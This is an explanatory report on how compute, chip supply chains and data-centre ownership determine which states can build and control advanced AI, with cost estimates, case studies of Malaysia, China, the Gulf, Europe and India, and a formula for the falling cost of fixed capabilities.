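# How Compute and Hardware Barriers Shape Which States Can Build and Control Advanced AI

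## What compute is and why it limits which states can build advanced AI

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It comes from thousands of specialised processors working together in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity. Few states make these processors, and few own large numbers of them or have the power supply to run them. Compute therefore helps determine which states can build advanced AI themselves and which depend on others for it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments already act on this by investing in chip production at home and restricting chip sales to competitors.

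### How to count compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training creates the model from data. Chips run examples through it, compare its output with the right answer and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, many millions of times. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One answer costs very little, but Vipra and Myers West note in *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that hundreds of millions of answers can cost more than the training did. A state that wants to use AI widely needs chips for inference even if it never trains a model.

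Almost all of this work is simple arithmetic. Each step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second (FLOP/s). AI chips mostly descend from graphics processors, which do many small calculations at once, as training requires. The best-known AI chip is the H100, from the US company Nvidia.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, give the formula that turns hardware into a total:

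total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It usually lies between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for the results of earlier steps. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good example, since the company published more about it than most developers do. Its report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a cluster of about 16,000 H100s (16,384, to be exact). Each has a peak speed of close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision that is standard for training. Meta reached a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure. Frontier training runs last two to four months, so suppose 70 days, at 86,400 seconds a day:

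16,384 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (70 × 86,400) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Erben and colleagues reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ by a different route, from the size of the model and of its training data.

Because chips differ in speed, quantities of them are usually given in H100-equivalents. The research organisation Epoch AI divides a chip's theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). (The H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at the 16-bit arithmetic in the calculation above.) By this measure, one H100 equals about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The roughly 800,000 AI chips that China's Huawei produced in 2025 amount to 530,000 H100-equivalents, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). The world total had passed 15 million when Epoch AI launched its sales data, according to its *Introducing the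 AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The unit covers only arithmetic speed, so two stocks with the same H100-equivalent can differ considerably in memory or in how fast the chips exchange data, both of which matter for large training runs.

### Why more compute has tended to give better models

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. A larger model can learn finer patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn, but both require more compute. Each token (a word or part of one) takes about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Total FLOP is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *MLSYSIM* combines this with an earlier finding that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP is then enough to train a model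 of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. A hundred times the compute would be enough for ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

Researchers found that the prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, a pattern they call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models that shows this trend. A developer can therefore estimate in advance how much a bigger training run will reduce the error, which helps explain why companies have been willing to spend so much on large runs.

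A model's prediction error is an imperfect guide to its usefulness. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts average scores over many tests only weakly, and scores on single tasks unreliably. Part of the reason is a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and gets a reward for success. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the US developer Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the error from the first stage, pretraining, does not depend on the second. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining error, 0.904 and 0.902, yet scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower error, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists some of these figures.

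These figures are evidence against using the size of one pretraining run to measure a model's ability, but much weaker evidence against the importance of compute, because the other ways to improve models use it too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the training compute for its R1 model on the later stages of training. Letting a finished model work longer on a problem also helps. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, shows that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute at inference.

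Pretraining still matters, although many observers concluded that scaling was over when GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the drop to developers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance and to a shortage of chips. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 chips, and OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's pretraining results have since improved sharply, beginning with GPT-5.3.

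### Why chips are easier to control than ideas or data

Building a model takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, and that the original holder still has them. A chip is a physical object, so while it is in one country's data centre, it is unavailable to every other country. A government can stop a shipment of chips far more easily than it can stop a published method from spreading.

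*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, adds that large clusters are hard to hide, that outsiders can measure what chips can do, and that very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power gives an idea of how well outsiders can measure it. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used that figure and the mix of chips on sale to estimate that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on the company's reported spending on cloud services, came to 1.64 million.

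That close agreement depends heavily on disclosure. For Huawei's 2025 output, You et al. had to choose between analysts' totals of about 700,000 and 800,000 chips and a US government figure of 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Chips are easier to count than ideas, but the count can still be off by a factor of four when the owner doesn't disclose it.

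Control over chips also does little to limit who can build small, specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. At the rate in the calculation above, Meta's cluster could have trained it in under five hours.

### A fixed capability and the moving frontier

The entry barrier is the chips, money, power and skill a state needs to reach a stated level of AI capability. Discussions of it often confuse what it would take to reach a fixed capability, such as training a model as good as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with what it would take to reach the frontier by matching the best model today.

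The cost of reaching a given AI capability falls because algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. In the GPT-4 era, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) extrapolated from current trends and forecast that this cost would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly fourfold every year. The direction is not in much doubt, and it affects regulation. The European Union places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

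The cost of matching the frontier, by contrast, has risen. Heim and colleagues found that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a roughly ninefold increase by June 2026. CNAS expected both trends, with an oligopoly at the frontier and older capabilities spreading rapidly.

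A state that bought a cluster like Meta's in 2024, with 16,384 H100s, could have trained a model close to the best of that year. With newer methods, it could train a better one on the same chips now, so its position has improved on the fixed measure. But its cluster would equal about 1 per cent of the compute OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The imagined state's cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. OpenAI's whole stock could do it in some 40 hours, if all of it could work on one job. So the state now has enough compute for the final training run, but it still can't reach the frontier because it lacks the methods that make such a run so productive, the people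 who know them, and the far larger stock of chips that leading companies use for experiments and for serving customers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, while calling compute an important foundation for the research. The barrier to reaching the frontier has risen, but a growing part of it lies outside the single training run that most regulations measure.

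The number of states that can build advanced AI depends on what "advanced" means. The number tends to grow each year if the word means a fixed level of ability, but it can stay very small or even shrink if the word means equal to the best models, even while every state's models improve.

### Four positions a state can be in

A state that cannot build frontier models may still have a good deal of control over the AI it uses, or almost none. It may make chips, own chips on its own territory, rent them abroad, or use another country's models, and it can do several of these at once.

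A state that makes chips, or supplies a manufacturing step that nobody else can perform, has influence over who gets them. It can refuse a sale before any training begins, but it has less influence after delivery because the chips will run whatever software their owner loads. Most chipmaking states also rely on each other, because the work is spread over several countries.

Owning chips on its own territory lets a state inspect them, regulate their use, and keep them running in a dispute, but it does not secure the next generation of chips. Chips on a state's territory may also belong to a foreign company. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study from Oxford and Aalto universities, therefore separates a data centre's location from the nationality of the company that owns it and the nationality of the company that designed its chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data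 centres outside the United States, examines the legal consequences of foreign ownership. Operators often have their headquarters in another country, which can use its authority over the company to exert control over a data centre abroad, so a government that hosts a foreign company's chips shares control of them.

Few countries even host AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers who counted the sites of large cloud companies found AI chips in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training. The count misses capacity in private and government clusters. It also makes many of the 24 countries look more capable than they are, since a site with training chips may have far too few to train a frontier model.

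Renting chips abroad can be enough to build advanced AI, since a customer chooses what to train and can take the finished model home. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their compute, but largely from firms in their own country. A state that rents across a border depends on both the host country and the chip owner's home country, and either may end the arrangement. Heim and colleagues note that data centre operators can also see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, even if they see little of the work itself.

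A state that uses another country's models has the least control but gets the benefits soonest. If it uses a model through an online service, it decides what to ask and what to do with the answers, while the supplier decides how the model behaves, when it changes and who may use it. If the supplier lets users download the model, the state can keep a copy and run it on its own chips, but this does not give it the means to train a successor. Several US companies now sell "sovereign" packages to governments in this situation. Stanford HAI finds that these can increase local control over data, infrastructure and model deployment, but often change the form of a state's dependence on the supplier. Many governments may accept that dependence. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET argue that, for countries away from the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it.

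### From building to monitoring

The barrier also affects who can keep watch on AI projects. Heim and colleagues argue that falling costs make such projects harder to detect and chips harder to withhold, although a few developers will probably still produce the most capable models for as long as extra compute pays off. A broader argument extends this to relations between states:

When the compute barrier is high, only a few states can build advanced AI. Those states also have the expertise, intelligence services and control over chip supplies to monitor what others are building. If the barrier falls, more states can build advanced AI, and their projects are harder to find because they are smaller.

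## The chip supply chain and the states that control it

An AI chip starts as a design, and companies in several countries have to work on it before anyone can use it to train a model. Some of these steps have only one supplier in the world.

### From a design to a working data centre

Chip designers plan the circuits and write the software that lets customers use them. Nvidia dominates this step. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the US think tank IAPS, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market in 2025 at 80 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI also counts the chips that cloud companies design for themselves, and by its count Nvidia's chips provide just over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. A rich enough company can therefore design its own AI chips. Google's, called TPUs, had a combined capacity equal to almost 4 million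 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. But Google and Amazon are also American, so the US government still has authority over the designers of nearly every AI chip outside China.

A chipmaker needs lithography machines to project the design's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* reports that one machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to reproduce the chip supply chain. That estimate may be high, because the paper favours a halt to AI development, which is easier to enforce if the chain is hard to copy. Still, ASML's continuing monopoly makes a long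 delay plausible. The Dutch government has the most direct control over this step, and the United States has considerable influence as an ally and as the main advocate of restricting equipment sales to China.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, then manufactures the chips for both Nvidia and Google. It took 72.5 per cent of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4. These figures include simple chips for televisions and laptops. TSMC's lead is larger for the most advanced processors, where IAPS estimates its share at 90 per cent. TSMC's most advanced established production lines are fully booked, so a state with the money and permission to buy chips may still have to wait for them.

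TSMC also leads in advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory closely enough for data to move quickly between them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), no current alternative has comparable scale or yield (the share of finished units that work). Samsung and SMIC also run chip factories, but to replace TSMC, a rival would have to match the quality of both its processors and its packaging in very large volumes. Taiwan therefore probably has more leverage over AI than any other state without a leading AI developer.

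High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made separately from the processor, consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nearly all of it comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. China's efforts give the best indication of how long it takes to replace these suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and forecasts that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. A large state with an established chip industry can therefore make progress within a few years but still be far behind. South Korea could cut off two of the three main suppliers by stopping HBM exports, though it gets less attention than Taiwan in discussions of AI.

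No state has a monopoly on data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to show that developers can turn empty land into an operating site in under two years. The obstacle is money, since a site typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt of total power (Epoch AI, 2025). The host state can use land, permits and the grid connection as leverage, but if it asks for too much, the developer can build in another country.

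States rank quite differently on electricity. Thirty gigawatts of data centres would use the equivalent of about 5 per cent of the average load on the US grid and 2.5 per cent of China's, but 90 per cent of the UK's. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from 2019–2025 trends and found that the leading site in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to be the main constraint on further growth, ahead of chips and money. Companies could partly avoid this constraint by spreading a training run over several sites. Many countries know how to build power stations and transmission lines, but building them takes years, so states with spare capacity or the ability to add it quickly have an advantage.

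A finished data centre needs engineers to run it and engineers who can improve the methods for training frontier models, and the second kind are much rarer. DayOne, a data centre operator with sites in Malaysia, has announced plans to train more than 1,000 people there to run such facilities. If Anyone Builds It estimates from the staff of the top AI companies that hundreds or low thousands of people can improve the training methods, though it concedes that a conservative estimate could be much higher. Salaries are a small part of the cost, as OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on its employees. A state could therefore afford such a team long before it could afford the chips, but these researchers can choose where they work, and a state with few chips has little to offer them.

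No state controls every link in the chip supply chain. The United States comes closest, with most of the designers, one of the memory makers and most of the data centres, but it needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. Several states can therefore block the development of advanced AI without being able to build it themselves. The Netherlands, for example, could stop the supply of new EUV machines but has no AI chip of its own. The United States can refuse its chips to almost any country, but it needs its partners' cooperation to keep making them.

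### Whose land, whose company, whose chips

The Oxford and Aalto study's three tests (territory, owner and chip designer) can put the same state in very different positions.

Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of AI supercomputing performance is located in the United States and 15 per cent in China. IAPS puts the European Union's share at 5 per cent. Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, now have marginal shares. Pilz and colleagues' data covers 500 systems but only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, because many owners publish little. The order of the countries is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

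The Oxford and Aalto census of cloud companies found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips, of which 27 were in EU countries, 26 in the United States and 22 in China, according to ITPro. The EU comes out slightly ahead because the method records which types of chip are available at a location but not how many, which OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges as its main limitation.

AI compute is more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total, some 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the top US companies.

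Koopmanschap and Barten break down the same data by owner. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies and another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The named companies are all American, so US companies own at least 78 per cent of the total. The other 3.36 million, about a sixth, belong to smaller companies or to owners that Epoch AI could not identify.

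China's share is thus 15 per cent in one source and 5 per cent in the other. The figures differ partly because Pilz and colleagues' data ends in early 2025, and China's share has since fallen as US companies bought chips faster. Their sample may also include an unusually large part of China's capacity. Foreign-owned chips in China do not explain the gap, because most chips there probably belong to Chinese companies. The 5 per cent figure is the better estimate of China's current share because it is newer and starts from sales of nearly all leading chips. It is probably somewhat low, since it leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

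AI compute is most concentrated when counted by the nationality of the chips' designers. The American companies Nvidia, Google and Amazon designed the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute, and China's Huawei is the only large alternative outside the United States. Huawei's entire production in 2025 came to less than 3 per cent of the world's stock. Even if a European government buys chips for a European company to run in Europe, the chips will almost certainly be designed by an American company and made in Taiwan.

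Epoch AI tracks 96 large sites, most of them in the United States. The table lists the five with the most power, along with Huawei's site at Horinger in northern China, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes.

| Site | Country | Owner of the chips | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
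| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Unknown | 473 | 584,000 | 1,230 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

The power figures are estimates based mostly on cooling equipment visible in satellite images. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They are accurate enough to show that Malaysia, which has no leading AI developer, hosts one of the world's largest AI sites.

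### What Malaysia can decide about the chips it hosts

The site, DayOne Nusajaya, is in Johor, just across the border from Singapore. Singapore imports its water and power, and in 2019 it stopped approving new data centres, when existing ones were already using 7 per cent of its electricity. Developers moved to Johor, where land is cheap and energy plentiful (Fortune, 2025). Builders began clearing the DayOne site in June 2023. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the site had 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 282,000 by January 2026 and 584,000 by October, at a total cost of $17.9 billion. That is more than the combined compute of all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025.

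Malaysia looks like an AI power only if chips are counted by where they are located. The chips at Nusajaya could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days if they could all work on one job at the 40 per cent utilisation typical of large runs. But DayOne has its headquarters in Singapore, Nvidia designed the chips, and Epoch AI could not establish who owns them.

The Malaysian authorities can decide whether the site may expand, how much electricity and water it gets, and what it pays for them. They can tax and inspect it, set rules on safety and data, and require the operator to hire locally. Because the chips are in Malaysia, the government could also legally require the operator to disclose who its customers are or to reserve some capacity for Malaysian users. In an emergency, the government could cut off the power.

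Malaysia has no say in whether it receives the next generation of chips, which depends on Nvidia's willingness to sell, TSMC's capacity and US export rules. Hosting the chips also gives Malaysia no right to the models that customers train on them and take back to their own countries. If the government seized the site, it would gain a very large stock of chips once, but it would have to run them without the supplier's support and could expect few further deliveries anywhere in the country.

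Another case in Malaysia shows that several countries can have a stake in the same chips. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has leased servers with Nvidia H100s there since February 2025, according to The Decoder. It leases them from Aolani Cloud, which has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and whose backers include a Singaporean venture capital firm. Nvidia said that US export rules were designed to allow this kind of arrangement, and Aolani said that its customers had no claim to the chips. The United States was meanwhile pressing Malaysia to help enforce those rules by monitoring the chips closely.

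Malaysia can still bargain with data center developers, and can probably ask more of them now than it could in 2023, because they have spent billions of dollars on buildings they cannot move. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* and Fortune both describe a region that companies from several countries want to use, and competition between US and Chinese operators gives Malaysia some leverage. But it bargains mostly over jobs, electricity and taxes, and much less over which AI models the companies train.

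### China, the Gulf, Europe, India and the states with nothing

China's Horinger site is close to the opposite case. Its land, owner and chip designer are all Chinese, so no foreign government can easily interfere with it. This independence is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $31,000 per H100-equivalent at Nusajaya. Horinger also uses two and a half times as much power for the same computing performance. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries because its grid carries about twice the load of the US grid. The shortage of chips is a harder limit. Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

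The Gulf states have money and energy but depend on American chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and on imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Saudi Arabia announced more than $80 billion of AI investments with US companies. Egan (2025) describes both in the CNAS study *Global Compute and National Security*. At $29 billion per gigawatt, the full Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $145 billion, which few states of any size could raise. The UAE would then have far more compute on its territory than any European country has today, but its access to chips would still depend on continued US approval. Egan recommends that the United States use this control to keep the Gulf states from overtaking it in compute.

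Unlike the Gulf, the European Union has a large market and skilled people, but expensive power and little of the world's compute. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act sorts computing services into four tiers. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that the requirements for European ownership and location get stricter as the work gets more sensitive. The law would give European governments more control over who runs the machines that handle their most sensitive data, but it cannot create a European alternative to Nvidia.

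The EU also plans AI "gigafactories", very large data centres with public support, to increase compute in Europe. At Nusajaya's cost per unit of compute, one gigafactory as large as Colossus 2 would cost about $34 billion, most of which would go to foreign chip suppliers. Smaller sites could train good models and serve European users but would not match the leading companies.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project that puts Europe's share of world compute at about 5 per cent, makes a case for spending the money anyway. It argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. This seems right for a dispute over access to models, because Europe could run substitutes on its own chips. In a dispute over the chips themselves, a stock of American hardware helps only until it is out of date.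 ASML probably gives Europe more leverage in that kind of dispute than any number of data centres would.

India is at an earlier stage. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that India has at least five AI computing hubs. Egan describes India and Brazil as emerging technology powers that the United States should win over with tailored intergovernmental agreements, partly to keep them from turning to China. This competition gives India a choice of suppliers that smaller states lack. But any such agreement would bring more American-designed chips to India without changing who controls their supply.

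More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, by the ITU's count. In the Oxford and Aalto census, Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in a public cloud, and South Africa the only African one. The World Bank finds a similar pattern across all data centres that rent out space: low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity and high-income countries have 77 per cent. The Bank does not conclude that every government should build its own, because computing is easy to trade across borders and a poor country may get more from renting it than from a data centre that its grid can barely supply. Most poor countries would be renting from American companies, since the United States accounts for an estimated 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports.

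No state can own the whole chain, so Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence". A government would list what it depends on at each level, from minerals to applications, then find second suppliers, form partnerships and insist on technical standards that let it switch between them. This works well for cloud services and models, which have several sellers, but badly for EUV machines and advanced packaging, because no government can diversify away from a company that has no rival. In those cases, a government's only safeguard is to have something the other side needs.

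### What a frontier project costs in 2026

The final training run is the cheapest part. OpenAI's accounts give a rough idea of the price of compute. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud services in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Over the year its stock grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the growth was steady in percentage terms, the average was about 900,000, and:

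$16 billion ÷ (900,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2 per H100-equivalent per hour

Prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, to about $2.60 per H100-hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 69 million H100-hours, so it would cost between $140 million and $180 million. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost ten times as much. At these prices, the final training run for most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have cost less than $200 million.

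That price applies only to a developer that already knows what to run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve users. In 2024, research and training took a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final runs. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the split has stayed the same, about $25 billion is for research and training, more than a hundred times the price of a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

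A frontier data centre costs tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimated the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In March 2025 the leading site was the original Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of power for computing in 2028. If cooling and other needs add a fifth to that, the site would cost nearly $80 billion at $29 billion per gigawatt.

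The table compares these costs with the government budget of a hypothetical middle-sized state. The state has a national income of $500 billion, and its government spends 30 per cent of that, or $150 billion a year.

| Item | Approximate cost | Share of one year's government budget |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | $0.18 billion | 0.1% |
| One training run of 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.8 billion | 1.2% |
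| A data centre like New Carlisle | $35 billion | 23% |
| OpenAI's compute for 2026 | $50 billion | 33% |

The state could fund the training run from a science budget, but the data centre would cost more than three years of defence spending at 2 per cent of national income. It could spread the cost of the building over a decade, but the chips would lose much of their relative value well before then. If the record capacity for a single site kept doubling every seven months, a site that matched the record on opening would have about an eighth of the record capacity 21 months later.

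The imagined state could instead rent computing capacity and stop paying once it had what it needed. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A similar contract would take a tenth of the state's budget, and the state would be bidding against companies that expect to earn the money back from customers.

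Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output and enough to pay for New Carlisle about every two weeks. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow. Their spending could therefore slow if lenders lost confidence. A fall in investment would probably make chips easier for states to buy, but it would not make a frontier programme affordable for a middle-sized state.

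### What it means that companies own the chips

Governments used to own the leading AI supercomputers. In 2019 the most powerful was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Pilz and colleagues estimate that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent that year to 80 per cent in 2025, by which time the company-owned Colossus was more than 50 times as powerful as Summit. The performance of the leading company systems has grown 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for public-sector systems. At those rates, the ratio of company to public-sector performance grows by about 40 per cent a year.

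When people say that the United States has most of the world's compute, they therefore mean that it has legal authority over the companies that own the chips. The US government can license exports, demand information, set conditions for government contracts and prosecute executives, and much of this authority extends to US companies' data centres abroad. But the government can't simply assign the chips to a task, as it could with Summit. To use them for a national project, it would have to pay the owners, persuade them or pass a law to compel them, and the companies have the money and lawyers to resist.

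The companies also make decisions that governments might have expected to make. They choose their customers and where to build, and their choice of sites affects where compute is located more than most national strategies do. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built Colossus 1 to train its own models and then agreed to rent it to Anthropic, a competitor. The deal transferred the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from one frontier developer to another, but a government that tracked only the chips' location and ownership would have missed it because neither changed.

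Ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some data centres belong jointly to a technology company, a property developer and outside investors, and that others are collateral for loans. In a crisis, several parties in different countries might have a claim on the same chips. Chinese ownership is also mostly private, and Epoch AI's figure for China covers the holdings of companies based there, not those of the Chinese state. Beijing has strong powers over its companies, but it too has to work through them.

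Companies use most of the world's AI compute for purposes other than frontier AI. The five largest frontier developers, all American, used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of some 20 million sold. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, advertising and ordinary cloud services. A government with authority over the owners could, in principle, redirect some of this capacity to a national AI project much faster than it could build new sites. Only the United States has a large reserve of this kind. China could do the same with a much smaller stock. Malaysia would first have to determine who owns the chips in the country.

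## How better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of a given capability

The cost of a fixed capability falls as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. How fast it falls largely determines how soon an ordinary state can afford a capability that at first only the richest developers could.

### The cost formula

The two effects multiply, so the cost after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ / (a × h)ᵗ

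C₀ is today's cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. The factor a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a is 3, a developer needs a third as many operations as the year before to train an equally good model. The factor h is the yearly gain in computing per dollar. If h is 1.35, a dollar buys 35 per cent more operations than the year before.

The time it takes for the cost to fall a thousandfold is:

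t = ln 1,000 / ln (a × h)

If hardware price-performance improves by a factor of h = 1.35 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a = 3, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 4.05 a year, and a thousandfold fall takes about 4.9 years. With a = 6, the cost falls by a factor of 8.1 a year, and a thousandfold fall takes about 3.3 years. The CNAS forecast of a thousandfold fall in five years therefore implies an algorithmic improvement of about threefold a year, which is at the low end of current estimates.

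A run equivalent to one that costs $180 million today, roughly the price of 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost about $11 million in two years if a is 3 and under $3 million if a is 6. These figures exclude the cost of experiments.

An h of 1.35 means that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.3 years. This is slightly slower than Moore's law, which says that chips double in complexity about every two years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses Moore's law as its measure of hardware progress, at 32-fold per decade, or 1.41-fold a year. An error of this size in h hardly matters, since using 1.41 instead of 1.35 shortens the 4.9 years only to 4.8.

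In a single year, though, h can differ greatly from its long-run average. Chip rental prices rose 30 per cent in early 2026. If the rise over a full year were also 30 per cent, h would be 0.77. With a at 3, the cost of a fixed capability would still fall, but only by a factor of 2.3.

States also face different prices. Computing capacity at Huawei's Horinger site cost about two and a half times as much as at Nusajaya. If capacity per dollar grows by 35 per cent a year, a state limited to Chinese chips is roughly three years behind on price. A state that can't buy more chips gains nothing from cheaper ones, but better algorithms still let it do more with the chips it has.

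### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing models of similar ability from different dates. Anson Ho describes the two main methods in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

In the simpler method, researchers choose a level of ability and find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. They plot compute against release date and fit a line, whose slope gives a. If the least compute needed to reach some level was 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 10²³ the next, a is 10.

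The other method uses data from many models to fit an equation that relates a model's ability to its training compute and release date. This uses more data, but the result can be badly wrong if the equation has the wrong form.

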